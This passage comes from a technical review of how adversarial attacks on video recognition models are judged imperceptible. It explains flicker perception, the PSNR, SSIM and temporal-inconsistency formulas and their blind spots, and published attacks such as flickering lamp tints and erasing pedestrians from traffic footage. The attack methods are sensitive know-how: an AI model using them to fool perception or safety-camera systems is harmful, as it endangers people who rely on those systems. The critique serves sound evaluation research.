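A pattern that stays fixed on the screen can still flicker on the retina when the eyes move. If they move at 10° per second, a coarse pattern of one cycle per degree flickers at 10 Hz, which is close to peak sensitivity. A fine pattern of six cycles per degree flickers at 60 Hz, which would mostly blur away. Coarse patterns are therefore more likely to be visible.

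Attention also helps. Haase and colleagues asked people to judge which way small striped patches were turning while the whole ring of patches rotated. People could do this at higher rotation speeds when a line pointed to a turning patch than when they had no useful cue, and they did worst when the line pointed to a patch that wasn't turning. A moderator who knows where an attack tends to leave marks might therefore see changes that other viewers miss.

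### From laboratory thresholds to ordinary viewing

Most threshold measurements come from people who know what they are looking for. Tsoneva and colleagues' participants heard one beep when each stimulus began and two when it ended. They kept their eyes on a cross, with nothing else on the wall. Someone watching a film for its story would probably need more contrast to notice the same flicker, but these experiments can't show how much more.

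*A contrast sensitivity model of the human visual system in modern conditions* (Mozhaeva, Cree and colleagues, 2024) tested flicker sensitivity in conditions closer to normal viewing, with an ordinary 22-inch monitor, no head restraint and mostly inexperienced viewers. On a uniform grey screen, sensitivity fell by a factor of about 3.8 for every 10 Hz increase in flicker frequency, compared with 4.4 in de Lange's older data. The general shape of the curve therefore stays the same with different equipment and viewers. The test still differed from normal viewing because participants adjusted the flicker themselves and could look for as long as they liked.

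It is risky to assume that ordinary viewers won't look at the altered part of a video. *Exploiting Change Blindness for Video Coding* (2024) tested whether heavier compression would go unnoticed if introduced gradually in regions that software predicted people would ignore. Viewers often reported looking at those regions. For some videos, they gave lower quality ratings when the change was spread over more frames, perhaps because they had longer to spot the damage.

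Being below threshold is also a looser standard than being imperceptible. At the usual threshold, people still choose correctly 75% of the time, whereas an imperceptible change would leave them at 50%. A perturbation just below threshold may therefore still be detectable over many trials. Several changes that are each too weak to see alone may also be visible together, which is why Tursun and Didyk combine patterns of different fineness and frequency in their model. A perturbation spread over thousands of pixels and dozens of frames contains many such changes, so checking each one against a threshold for simple flicker can't establish that the whole is invisible.

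## What PSNR and SSIM measure, and where they mislead on video

Viewing tests take time and money, so many papers on video attacks report computed scores instead, usually PSNR and SSIM. Engineers have long used these scores to measure how much compression degrades a picture. Both compare the attacked video with the original, so they can't show whether the attacked video looks normal on its own.

### The two formulas

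PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE). Software subtracts each original pixel value from the attacked one, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the pixels and colours in the frame:

MSE = average of (attacked value − original value)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the largest possible pixel value, and the result is in decibels (dB). If every value changes by 4 levels, the MSE is 16 and the PSNR is 36.1 dB. Doubling every change lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB. Two identical frames have an MSE of zero, so their PSNR is infinite.

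SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two frames one small window at a time:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

In this formula, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average pixel values in the original and attacked windows. The variances σ₁² and σ₂² measure the contrast within each window, and the covariance σ₁₂ is high when the same spots are bright in both. C₁ and C₂ are constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit video, that keep the fractions stable in very dark or very plain windows. The left-hand fraction compares brightness, and the right-hand one compares contrast and pattern.

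A frame's SSIM score is the average of the scores for all its windows. Identical frames score exactly 1, and a reversed pattern can score below zero. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) details the standard method, which uses windows 11 pixels wide and gives the most weight to the centre of each. Most software applies it only to a greyscale version of the frame.

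### From one frame to a whole video

Neither formula has a term for time, so researchers score the frames separately and combine the results. For PSNR, they do this in two ways. *AudioLift* (2026), a paper on generating talking heads, computes PSNR for every frame and averages the decibels. *UniWorld* (2026), which describes a system for generating video of simulated worlds, averages the squared error over each video before taking the logarithm. Averaging the frame scores never gives a lower result than averaging the error first, and the two results are equal only if every frame has the same MSE. The gap can be very large when an attack alters only a few frames.

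SSIM has versions that follow motion from frame to frame, but Venkataramanan and colleagues note that people mostly apply it one frame at a time. They also call SSIM a "bendable ruler" because different programs give different SSIM scores for the same pictures. *AudioLift* uses one program with 7×7-pixel windows, and *UniWorld* uses another with 8×8-pixel blocks. The difference between an SSIM of 0.95 in one attack paper and 0.93 in another may therefore come from the choice of software.

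### What the budget settles in advance

With a budget of ε levels, no squared difference can exceed ε², so the MSE can't exceed ε² either, and this puts a floor under the PSNR:

PSNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(255 / ε)

PSNR reaches this floor when every value moves by the full budget. The table gives the floor for four budgets and the SSIM of three perturbations whose PSNR is exactly at the floor. The first brightens a whole mid-grey scene by the full budget. The other two move each pixel up or down by the full budget at random, which produces grain, one on a plain grey area and the other on strong texture (pixel values with a standard deviation of 40 levels). The SSIM values are calculated from the formula.

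| Budget (levels) | Lowest possible PSNR | SSIM, whole scene brightened | SSIM, grain on plain grey | SSIM, grain on strong texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.1 dB | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 0.9995 | 0.79 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 0.993 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

A paper that allows changes of 8 levels and reports a PSNR of 30 dB may therefore only be restating its budget. The figure can still sound reassuring, because people associate it with ordinary compression. *An Algorithm for Repairing Low-Quality Video Enhancement Techniques Based on Trained Filter* (2011) gives 30 to 50 dB as the typical range for compressed pictures. Any attack with a budget of 8 levels has a PSNR in that range or above it, whatever the result looks like.

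A score well above the floor is somewhat informative. If the changes were spread evenly between −8 and +8 levels, the PSNR would be 34.8 dB, so a result of 35 dB would show that the attack left much of its budget unused.

In the table, the same grain gets a far better SSIM score on strong texture than on plain grey, while its PSNR is the same on both. SSIM is closer to human perception here, since people find noise harder to see in detailed areas. But brightening the whole frame has almost no effect on SSIM, because it leaves the right-hand fraction at exactly 1 and barely changes the left-hand one. This is a serious weakness for video, since a brightness change across the whole frame is easy to see once it flickers.

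### The same errors in a different order

The main blind spot follows from the averaging. Write e₁, e₂, … eₙ for the squared errors of the n frames in a clip. The pooled PSNR depends on their sum, and the frame-averaged PSNR depends on the sum of their logarithms. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If an attacker takes the perturbation meant for frame 3, adds it to frame 10 instead, and shuffles all the others in the same way, each piece keeps its squared error and the PSNR of the clip stays the same. (The only exception is when a value hits 0 or 255 and has to stop there.)

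SSIM also depends on the underlying picture, so the argument holds exactly for SSIM only when the scene is still. In a moving scene, shuffling the perturbation would change the average SSIM somewhat, but for reasons unrelated to flicker.

An attack could alter a still, mid-grey scene of 32 frames in two ways. In the first version, every pixel is 4 levels too bright for the first 16 frames and 4 levels too dark for the rest, so the brightness changes once. In the second, bright and dark frames alternate, so it changes 31 times. Both versions contain the same frames in a different order, and both have a PSNR of 36.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.9995.

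A constant shift of +4 levels gets almost the same scores as the alternating version. The PSNR is again 36.1 dB, because squaring removes the sign of each error, and the SSIM differs only in the fifth decimal place. But only the alternating version flickers, and at 25 frames per second its flicker has at least ten times the contrast that people need to see it on a plain grey screen.

Setting a stricter pass mark doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the original has a steady pixel value of 128 and the attacked version alternates between 128 and 129 from frame to frame, which is still enough to see on a plain screen. The pooled PSNR is 51.1 dB and the SSIM is above 0.9999, scores that few attacks reach.

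Engineers have long known about these properties. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014), a survey, lists both among the weaknesses of squared error, which stays the same when the pixels of the two pictures are rearranged in the same way or when the sign of an error is reversed. *A hybrid video quality metric for analyzing quality degradation* (2014) judged PSNR and SSIM inefficient for measuring damage over time, such as dropped frames.

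In a more recent example, PSNR got worse while flicker improved. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026), a paper on compact ways of representing video for AI models, calls frame-averaged scores "by construction blind" to fluctuating errors. When a model was trained to match the changes between neighbouring frames as well as the frames themselves, the paper's measure of flicker improved slightly, from 4.280 to 4.249, while PSNR fell from 28.27 to 28.11 dB. The differences are tiny, but anyone choosing by PSNR would have picked the model trained on frames alone, which flickered more.

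### One bad frame among many good ones

Averaging over a clip hides the damage from attacks that alter only a few frames. Suppose an attack changes every value in one frame of a 32-frame clip by 16 levels and leaves the other 31 unchanged. The altered frame alone has a PSNR of 24.0 dB. Pooling the squared error over the whole clip divides it by 32, which raises the PSNR by 10 · log₁₀(32), or about 15 dB.

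Averaging the frame scores doesn't work here, because the 31 identical frames each have an infinite PSNR. *TVRN* (2026), a paper on reducing and restoring a video's frame rate, pools the squared error for this reason. *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which presents an attack that changes a video's visual style, instead adds 0.00001 to every MSE, so an identical frame scores 98.1 dB. In the example, this gives a very high average that depends mostly on the constant.

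| How the clip's PSNR is computed | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered frame alone | 24.0 dB |
| Squared error pooled over 32 frames | 39.1 dB |
| Frame scores averaged, with 0.00001 added to each MSE | 95.8 dB |
| Frame scores averaged, with 0.0000000001 added to each MSE | 144.3 dB |

The video is identical in the last two rows. SSIM doesn't require such a constant, but averaging it over the clip hides the frame just as well. On a mid-grey scene, the clip's average SSIM is 0.9998.

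The constant probably explains why *StyleFool* reports an average PSNR of 64.95 dB but an SSIM of only 0.926 when it compares one set of restyled videos with their final attacked versions. These numbers are hard to reconcile if a typical video scored 65 dB, because only about one value in 48 would have changed, by a single level, and the SSIM would be almost exactly 1. The average PSNR would also be near 65 dB if about half the videos didn't change at all in this last step and scored 98.1 dB, while the rest scored around 30 dB. Cao and colleagues do report that about half of the restyled videos in their untargeted attacks already fooled the model and needed no further changes.

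Reporting the worst frame avoids this dilution. Li, Aich and colleagues took the lowest frame PSNR in each attacked video and averaged these minimums across videos. For attacks on C3D with the Jester gesture dataset, the average was 28.30 dB for their own black-box method and 28.60 dB for an earlier one that uses the video's motion. They limited the change to each pixel to 10 levels, so PSNR could not fall below 28.13 dB. In the worst frames, their attack therefore changed nearly every pixel by almost the full limit, typically about 9.8 levels.

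The third attack in their comparison changes only selected regions of selected frames. Li, Aich and colleagues set no budget for it because they considered such a sparse perturbation less perceptible. Its worst frames averaged 22.06 dB, or a typical change of about 20 levels. A score pooled over the whole clip could have made this attack look like the mildest of the three, because the unchanged frames would have raised the score.

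The worst-frame score should be used more widely, but it measures only the distortion within a single frame, so it misses flicker between frames. The alternating ±4 flicker scores 36.1 dB in its worst frame, the same as its average.

### A small altered region in a large frame

Averaging over the pixels in a frame can hide a concentrated change, just as averaging over the frames in a clip can. If an attack alters only 1% of a frame, the PSNR for the whole frame is 20 dB higher than the PSNR for the altered part.

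Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) measured both PSNR and SSIM in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*. Their attack erases pedestrians from traffic-camera footage by pasting in background from earlier frames. It targets an object detector, which locates people in a picture, not a video classifier, but the scores work the same way. In 191 frames from an intersection in South Carolina, the attack removed up to 97.59% of the detections.

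With one of the two detectors tested, PSNR was about 40.18 dB and SSIM was 0.998 over whole frames, but inside the altered regions they were about 15.6 dB and 0.50 to 0.55. The 24.6 dB gap is consistent with an altered region that fills roughly 0.35% of the frame, or about 60×120 pixels in a high-definition picture. The whole-frame scores would usually be considered excellent, even though anyone comparing the original and altered frames would notice that a person had vanished.

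Hasan and colleagues scored the regions separately because unmodified areas may dominate the whole-frame scores. In this case, the whole-frame scores make the change seem harder to perceive than it is. They also warn against reading the low regional scores as a sign of poor workmanship. The original region contains a pedestrian and the new one contains empty road, so even a flawless forgery would score badly. Someone who saw only the attacked footage might find nothing wrong with it, so the regional scores are too harsh as evidence of whether the change would go unnoticed.

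Averaging over altered regions can mislead too. Regional PSNR was about 10 dB higher with the other detector, which often mistook background for pedestrians. The attack therefore replaced many patches of background with nearly identical background, which raised the average without making the removals of actual pedestrians any less drastic.

### Where SSIM and eyesight disagree

Authors often report SSIM alongside PSNR because they regard it as closer to human vision. In *Understanding SSIM*, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) found that SSIM can overstate or understate the visible difference between two images, even for still pictures. They treat a score of 0.99 or more as the conventional sign that two images are indistinguishable.

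Some plainly visible differences still get an SSIM of about 0.99. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller show pairs of plain grey images that look different but score as similar. By the SSIM formula, raising a mid-grey image from level 128 to level 147, a change more than twice the typical attack budget, still gives 0.99. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also took plain colours and reduced the red, green or blue component until the score was about 0.99, and each difference was obvious. The score stays high because the images are converted to greyscale, and many different colours convert to the same grey. An attack that raises red while lowering green could therefore leave a greyscale SSIM almost unchanged, although PSNR computed on all three colours would fall.

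Near black, SSIM instead exaggerates small differences. A black image and one at level 2 are hard to tell apart, because level 2 gives off less than a thousandth of a screen's maximum light, yet their SSIM is only 0.62. The same two-level difference near white scores almost 1. At level 26, the score against black is already about 0.01, so further brightening can hardly lower it. The SSIM of an attacked video therefore depends partly on how dark its scenes are, and a night-time clip may score worse than a daytime one because of differences that viewers wouldn't notice.

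Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also question how much SSIM adds to squared error. The connection becomes clear if one subtracts each fraction in the formula from 1:

1 − brightness fraction = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

1 − pattern fraction = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

The two numerators, (μ₁ − μ₂)² and (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂), add up to the squared error of the window. SSIM therefore splits the squared error into a part due to brightness and a part due to pattern, then divides the first by a measure of the window's brightness and the second by a measure of its contrast. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller cite tests by Dosselmann and Yang, who compared SSIM with squared error over a range of images and found that one accounted for 93% to 100% of the variation in the other.

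The division can still matter a great deal, as the grain on plain grey and on strong texture shows. But a high PSNR and a high SSIM aren't independent evidence, because both are computed from the same pixel differences, one frame at a time, and so both miss how those differences change between frames.

SSIM can also give very low scores to changes that viewers can't see. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a checkerboard of single black and white pixels with its inverse, which is the same pattern moved sideways by one pixel. At normal viewing distance, both can look like the same even grey, but the SSIM is −0.9964, close to the lowest possible value. The PSNR is also very low, at 0 dB, because every pixel changes by 255 levels.

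Ordinary photographs show a milder version of the problem. In *Quantifying Visual Image Quality*, Duanmu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared altered versions of one photograph, each with an MSE of 300, or a PSNR of 23.4 dB. SSIM was 0.982 after brightening, 0.803 after adding noise, 0.637 after a vertical shift and 0.427 after rotation, although shifting and rotating don't damage the picture the way noise does. An attack that shifted a whole video by a pixel could therefore score worse than one that covered it in grain. If the shift went back and forth on every frame, viewers would probably see the picture tremble, but the score would be much the same as for a constant shift.

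### What the scores are good for

The main arguments for PSNR and SSIM are practical. Duanmu and colleagues describe squared error, from which PSNR is calculated, as simple to compute, clear in its physical meaning and convenient for optimization. About twenty years before their paper, PSNR could still compete with the best perceptual scores. Anyone with the original and altered videos can reproduce a PSNR or SSIM score if the paper names the software and the averaging rule. A viewing study takes weeks, and its results vary somewhat depending on the viewers.

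SSIM also tracks people's opinions fairly well under the right conditions. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested 13 versions of it on a standard set of damaged photographs, and the correlation with viewers' quality ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. On a set of 150 videos damaged by compression and transmission errors, the correlations were lower and depended more on the software, ranging from 0.46 to 0.75. Viewers in both tests rated quality, so the results don't show whether people can detect a small, deliberate change. A video can get good quality ratings even when everybody can see the change.

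The same score can also correspond to different viewer ratings in different collections. Venkataramanan and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from SSIM. Its typical error on the photographs was 0.12 when they fitted it to those photographs, but 0.46 when they fitted it to the videos instead. We therefore have no good reason to expect a universal cut-off above which an attacked video counts as clean. Later scores, such as VMAF, learn from viewers' ratings, but those viewers must still have judged the same thing the evaluation is meant to measure.

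PSNR and SSIM are most useful for comparing similar changes to the same videos. The 2011 paper on video enhancement cites a finding by Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari that PSNR is reliable while the content and compression method stay the same, but unreliable once the content changes. For attacks, a fair comparison would test one method at budgets of 4 and 8 levels, on the same clips and with the same software. A higher score would then very likely mean a less visible change. The scores are much less reliable for comparing a flickering tint with sparse grain, or one paper's UCF-101 videos with another's.

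The floor on PSNR also provides a quick check on a paper's claims. If a paper reports that an attack changed values by at most 8 levels but its average PSNR is 27 dB, either some values changed by more than that or something else, such as resizing or compression, altered the video before the researchers scored it.

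## Measures of flicker and temporal inconsistency

Software has to compare a video's frames with each other to measure flicker, which PSNR and SSIM miss. In a still scene, it can subtract one frame from the next. In a moving scene, the difference would mostly come from movement, so the software first estimates how everything moved and shifts one frame to match the other.

### Following motion from frame to frame

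Optical flow is a map of the apparent movement between two frames. It gives each pixel two numbers, u and v, for how far the point shown there moved horizontally and vertically. Many methods assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. For small movements, that gives one equation per pixel:

Iₓ · u + Iᵧ · v + Iₜ = 0

Here Iₓ and Iᵧ are the slopes of the brightness across and down the picture, in levels per pixel, and Iₜ is the change in brightness at that pixel between the two frames. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so each method needs a further assumption. The Lucas–Kanade method, for example, assumes that all the pixels in a small window move together. The assumption doesn't help inside a plain area such as a clear sky, where both slopes are zero and any motion fits equally well.

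Optical flow estimation usually assumes that a point keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next, and flicker breaks this assumption. Suppose a sky gets brighter by 2 levels per pixel from left to right, and an attack brightens the whole next frame by 8 levels. Each pixel in the sky then has the same value as if the sky had moved 4 pixels to the left. Software that estimates flow from the attacked video may therefore treat some of the flicker as movement and correct for it. Estimating the flow from the original video avoids this problem.

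Warping uses the flow to rebuild one frame from another. If a car moves 6 pixels to the right, column 100 of the new frame shows the part of the car that was in column 94 of the old one, so the software copies the value from column 94. When a point lands between pixels, the software averages the neighbours, which blurs the picture slightly. The warping error is the difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one.

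Some points have no counterpart in the earlier frame, such as road that a moving car has just uncovered. To find them, the software computes the optical flow in both directions and follows each point to the other frame and back. A point that doesn't return close to where it started gets a weight of 0 in an occlusion mask, which excludes it from the comparison. All other points get a weight of 1.

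### From painted videos to a flicker score

Warping error came to this field from research on making videos look like paintings. When software repaints each frame separately, the brushstrokes jump about. *Artistic style transfer for videos* (Ruder, Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) reduced this by penalizing differences between painted frames along the paths that points follow in the original video. For each pixel, the penalty is the squared difference between its value and the value warped from another frame, multiplied by the mask. The method also compared frames further apart, so that an object would look the same before and after something passed in front of it.

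Ruder and colleagues tested the method on Sintel, a set of scenes from a computer-animated film. Because the scenes are computer-generated, their true motion is known, and researchers can separate flicker from errors in the estimated optical flow, which they can't do this way with real videos.

Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureFool*, turned the penalty into a score for attacked videos, which they call temporal inconsistency (TI). They credit it to a later article by the same three researchers, *Artistic style transfer for videos and spherical images* (2017). The error between frames t and m is:

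E(t, m) = average over all pixels and colours of [ mask × |frame t − warped frame m| ]

For a clip of T frames, the score is:

TI = Σ [ E(t, 1) + E(t, t − 1) ] / 2(T − 1), summed over t = 2 to T

TI compares each frame with the one before it to detect sudden changes, and with the first frame to detect slow drift. A higher TI means more inconsistency.

The arithmetic is easy for a still scene of 16 frames, because nothing moves and the mask is 1 everywhere. The table gives the two sums in pixel levels, and TI is their total divided by 30.

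| Change to a still scene | Differences from previous frame | Differences from first frame | TI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame 4 levels brighter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternately 4 levels brighter and 4 darker | 15 × 8 = 120 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 6.1 |
| One middle frame 64 levels brighter | 2 × 64 = 128 | 64 | 6.4 |
| First frame 64 levels brighter | 64 | 15 × 64 = 960 | 34.1 |
| 4 levels brighter for eight frames, then 4 darker | 8 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 2.4 |
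| Brightness rising by 1 level per frame | 15 | 120 | 4.5 |

TI distinguishes a constant offset from an alternating one, which PSNR can't do. But it gives steady flicker and a single bright flash similar scores, 6.1 and 6.4, even though they look very different. The original squared penalty would separate them clearly, at about 49 and 410, because squaring gives large errors more weight. PSNR also separates them, at 36.1 dB and 24.0 dB.

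The flash scores over five times as much if it falls in the first frame, because every later frame is then compared with the flashed frame. A viewer would see much the same flash in either position. The slow rise in brightness doesn't flicker, yet it scores almost three-quarters as much as the alternating version.

TI also treats each pixel separately. If every pixel in every frame becomes 6 levels brighter or darker at random, the expected score is 6.0, about the same as for the alternating brightness, but the random changes produce only fine grain, which is much harder to see. As with PSNR, averaging over the frame dilutes local changes. A patch that covers 1% of the picture and alternates between 100 levels too bright and 100 too dark scores only 1.5.

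### The flickering attack

Pony and colleagues designed their attack around flicker and tried to limit it directly. Within each frame, the attack adds the same colour offset to every pixel, so it uses only three numbers per frame, for red, green and blue. Their version of I3D takes 90 frames at 224×224 pixels, so the perturbation has 270 adjustable numbers for a clip of about 13.5 million values.

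A uniform tint looks the same wherever the scene moves, so its changes can be measured without optical flow. With δₜ as the offset in frame t, and each sum running over all T frames and three colours, the attack uses two penalties:

D₁ = (1/3T) · Σ δₜ²

D₂ = (1/3T) · Σ (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + (1/3T) · Σ (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

D₁, the thickness penalty, keeps the tint faint. D₂, the roughness penalty, has two terms. The first limits the change from one frame to the next, and the second limits spikes and sudden reversals. The formulas treat the clip as a loop, so the first frame follows the last.

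Software then minimizes a weighted sum of these penalties and a loss that reaches zero once a wrong label scores higher than the correct one by a chosen margin. After that, only the penalties are left to reduce, so the tint gets fainter and smoother while the video stays misclassified. In one run, the label changed after 40 steps, and the software kept reducing the perturbation for hundreds more.

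Pony and colleagues report two simpler averages. Thickness is the mean size of the offset, and roughness is the mean size of its change from frame to frame. Both are percentages of the full pixel range, so 1% is about 2.5 levels. The table also includes R(2+1)D, a convolutional network that filters across space and time in separate steps.

| What the perturbation must fool | Model | Fooling ratio | Thickness | Roughness |
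|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One particular video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Any video of one class | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video, from any starting frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The tint made for a single video is faint. Against I3D, it changed by about 2 levels per frame on average, the same step as an alternation of ±1 level. People can see that alternation on a plain grey screen but might well miss it in a busy scene. The universal perturbation averages about 40 levels, five times the usual budget, and changes by about 40 levels from each frame to the next. A claim that the flicker goes unnoticed could therefore apply only to the tint made for a single video.

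The main evidence that smoothness matters is the juggling video, where the researchers judged a larger but smoother tint less noticeable than a smaller, rougher one. With only the thickness penalty, the tint had a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. With only the roughness penalty, thickness rose to 7.45% and roughness fell to 2.20%. The researchers report no viewer panel, and they deliberately chose a video that was hard to attack so that the perturbations would be large enough to show the difference.

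The two penalties also led to different flicker frequencies. For a tint that varies as a steady wave, roughness divided by thickness equals 2 · sin(πf/F), where f is the flicker frequency and F the frame rate. At 25 frames per second, the two juggling perturbations would correspond to waves of about 7.6 Hz and 1.2 Hz. The smaller tint, at 7.6 Hz, is closer to the frequencies people see best, which fits the researchers' judgement. These frequencies are only a rough guide because real perturbations aren't single waves. Waves of either size would also be easy to see on a plain grey screen.

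### Any video, any moment, and a lamp

Pony and colleagues trained a universal perturbation on about 20,000 Kinetics-400 videos and tested it on 5,000 others. They also compared it with random flicker of similar strength, an important control because strong flicker might confuse a classifier whatever its pattern.

With offsets capped at 20% of the pixel range, or 51 levels, the designed perturbation fooled I3D 93.0% of the time. The same offsets in shuffled order fooled it 42.0% of the time, and a random sequence of the perturbation's highest and lowest values did so 48.0% of the time. So at this strength, random flicker was about half as effective as the designed version. With a cap of 5%, or about 13 levels, which is still looser than the usual 8, the designed version fooled I3D only 26.2% of the time, compared with roughly 12% for the same two random versions.

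The universal attack also worked on three other networks, with fooling ratios from 77.1% to 90.3%. At the 20% cap, perturbations designed for one of these networks fooled another 55.8% to 74.6% of the time. The researchers didn't test transfer to or from I3D, which takes clips of a different size.

As in the attack on live surveillance video, an attacker outside the computer can't know where each clip begins. The researchers similarly trained a looping perturbation from random starting points so that it needs no synchronization. Its fooling ratio was 83.1%, about 10 percentage points lower than before, and the tint was somewhat thicker.

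They then tested the attack in a real room, using a colour LED bulb that a computer controlled over Wi-Fi. They set the bulb's normal brightness to about half its maximum so that the attack could dim the light as well as brighten it. They adjusted the colours to match the camera's response and used smoother patterns because the bulb takes time to change. The camera filmed at 25 frames per second, and I3D classified the latest 90 frames twice a second.

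For one demonstration, the researchers recorded someone ironing, designed a perturbation for that recording, and played it through the lamp in a similar scene with different clothing and positions. The model's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing". The change was delayed because the model's 90-frame input covers 3.6 seconds. The correct label took about as long to return after the lamp stopped flickering. The other demonstration used a universal pattern, which needed no recording of the scene. The researchers showed examples of both but gave no success rate for the lamp.

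They acknowledge that people can see the universal lamp pattern, but argue that it could still work where nobody is watching, or where viewers notice the flicker without connecting it with an attack. The second argument is about plausibility, which thickness and roughness can't test because they measure only the light, not how people interpret it.

### Does the perturbation move with the scene?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, attacked models that answer questions about videos, with a budget of 16 levels. They measured consistency in the perturbation alone, using a score called normalized flow consistency (NFC):

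NFC = 1 − ‖W(δₜ₋₁) − δₜ‖ / ‖δₜ‖

Here δₜ is the whole perturbation in frame t, W warps the previous frame's perturbation to follow the video's motion, and ‖ ‖ is the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation that moves with the objects in the scene, as if painted on them, has a score of 1.

Zhang and colleagues' attack scored 0.84, and uniform noise scored −0.53. Two earlier attacks, AnyAttack and GCMA, scored −4.07 and −5.99. Noise drawn afresh for every frame has no direction of movement, but its expected score is about 1 − √2, or −0.41. The formula therefore doesn't support their interpretation of negative scores as a sign that a perturbation moves against the video's content.

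The very low average scores probably come from a few frames in which the perturbation almost vanished, making the denominator tiny. If a perturbation keeps the same overall size, NFC can't fall below −1, the score when every value reverses its sign between frames. A score of −5.99 requires the warped perturbation from the previous frame to be about six times as large as the current one, which can't continue for many frames in a row under a 16-level limit. The averages are therefore poor evidence that GCMA flickers several times as much as noise.

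NFC also doesn't depend on the strength of the perturbation, because doubling every value doubles both norms and leaves the score the same. A garish pattern of ±100 levels scores 1 if it follows the objects perfectly, while a tint that alternates by ±1 level scores −1.

The NFC results mark two attacks that apply fixed perturbations across frames as not applicable, although the formula doesn't require excluding them. A fixed pattern would score a perfect 1 in a still scene and lower in a moving scene, where objects would move while the pattern stayed in place.

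Zhang and colleagues attribute the consistency of their attack to its training. The network that generates the perturbation processes each frame separately, and its loss has no term for flicker. But in the last stage of training, they grouped frames from the same video, with the same question and answer, so that similar frames would lead to similar perturbations. The explanation is reasonable, but they don't report the NFC for a version trained without that stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

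### The same phrase for a property of features

Other attacks deliberately break "temporal consistency", but they mean something else by it. As a classifier processes a frame, it computes features, which are lists of numbers that summarize what the frame contains. The similarity between the features a and b of two frames is:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two frames' lists of features. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In ordinary videos, neighbouring frames have very similar features.

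Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, designed a universal perturbation to disrupt the consistency between video frames, using only still pictures and an image classifier. They added different frames of a 32-frame perturbation to the same picture, treated the results as a short video, and adjusted the perturbation to make the features of frames one or two steps apart less similar. The loss also pushed the features of the altered pictures away from those of the originals.

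Across six video models trained on Kinetics-400, the perturbation succeeded 79.3% of the time on average. An earlier image-based method, which Kim and colleagues adapted for comparison, reached 65.9%. On UCF-101, the figures were 52.0% and 30.5%.

A perturbation of only two frames, repeated throughout the video, performed comparably. It flickers as fast as the frame rate allows. If the two patterns were unrelated and every value were at the 16-level limit, a still 16-frame scene would have a TI of about 12.3, twice that of the ±4 alternation. Kim and colleagues rely on the 16-level limit to keep the change imperceptible, but that limit does not restrict how fast the pattern changes.

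*Breaking Temporal Consistency* deliberately makes features less consistent from frame to frame, but the pixels in the attacked video need not flicker to the same degree. Adversarial attacks generally work this way, since a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features. Conversely, a classifier trained to cope with changing light might give nearly the same features for a bright frame and a dark one, although any viewer would see the flicker.

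The terminology gets more confusing in *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). This attack starts from a publicly available video model and tries to fool other systems that people have built on it. One part of its objective is a "temporal consistency loss":

loss = average over neighbouring frames of (1 − similarity of their features)

The attack raises this loss, so a stronger attack by this measure produces less consistent features. A reader who sees only the name of the loss could easily mistake it for a safeguard against flicker.

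The temporal loss also contributed little to the attack's strength. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on systems that find when actions occur in long videos, whose average precision was about 50% without an attack. With the other two parts of the objective in place, adding the temporal loss lowered precision from 4.00% to 3.32% in one version of the attack and from 1.42% to 1.23% in another. Most of the drop in precision came from a different part, which contrasts the features of original and attacked frames.

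Li, Ni and Pang (2025) use a third meaning in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*. They encourage neighbouring frames to have similar gradients, so that the attack pushes them in similar directions. In their view, methods that make frames more diverse make the attack's direction swing back and forth, which weakens it. Their strategy is nearly the opposite of Kim and colleagues'. Similar gradients would tend to produce similar perturbations in neighbouring frames, and so perhaps less flicker, but the purpose is to fool more models.

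When a paper mentions temporal consistency, readers should check what it compares. Only a comparison of pixels is relevant to what people see, and even then, measuring the attacked video can give a different result from measuring the perturbation.

### Where the scores mislead

A TI score means little without the original video's score, because clean videos don't score zero. Compression noise, moving shadows, changes in exposure and errors in the flow all leave differences after warping. In a detailed area where brightness changes by 10 levels per pixel, a flow error of half a pixel leaves a difference of about 5 levels, almost as much as the alternating flicker scores on a still scene.

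Tang and colleagues report TI for attacked videos but not for the originals, so their scores combine the inconsistency the attack added with the inconsistency already in the video. A better test would compute TI for both versions, using the original's flow and mask each time, and report the difference. With a budget of 8 levels, that difference can't exceed 16. It can be negative, because an attack or compression that blurs fine detail may reduce the error caused by inaccurate flow.

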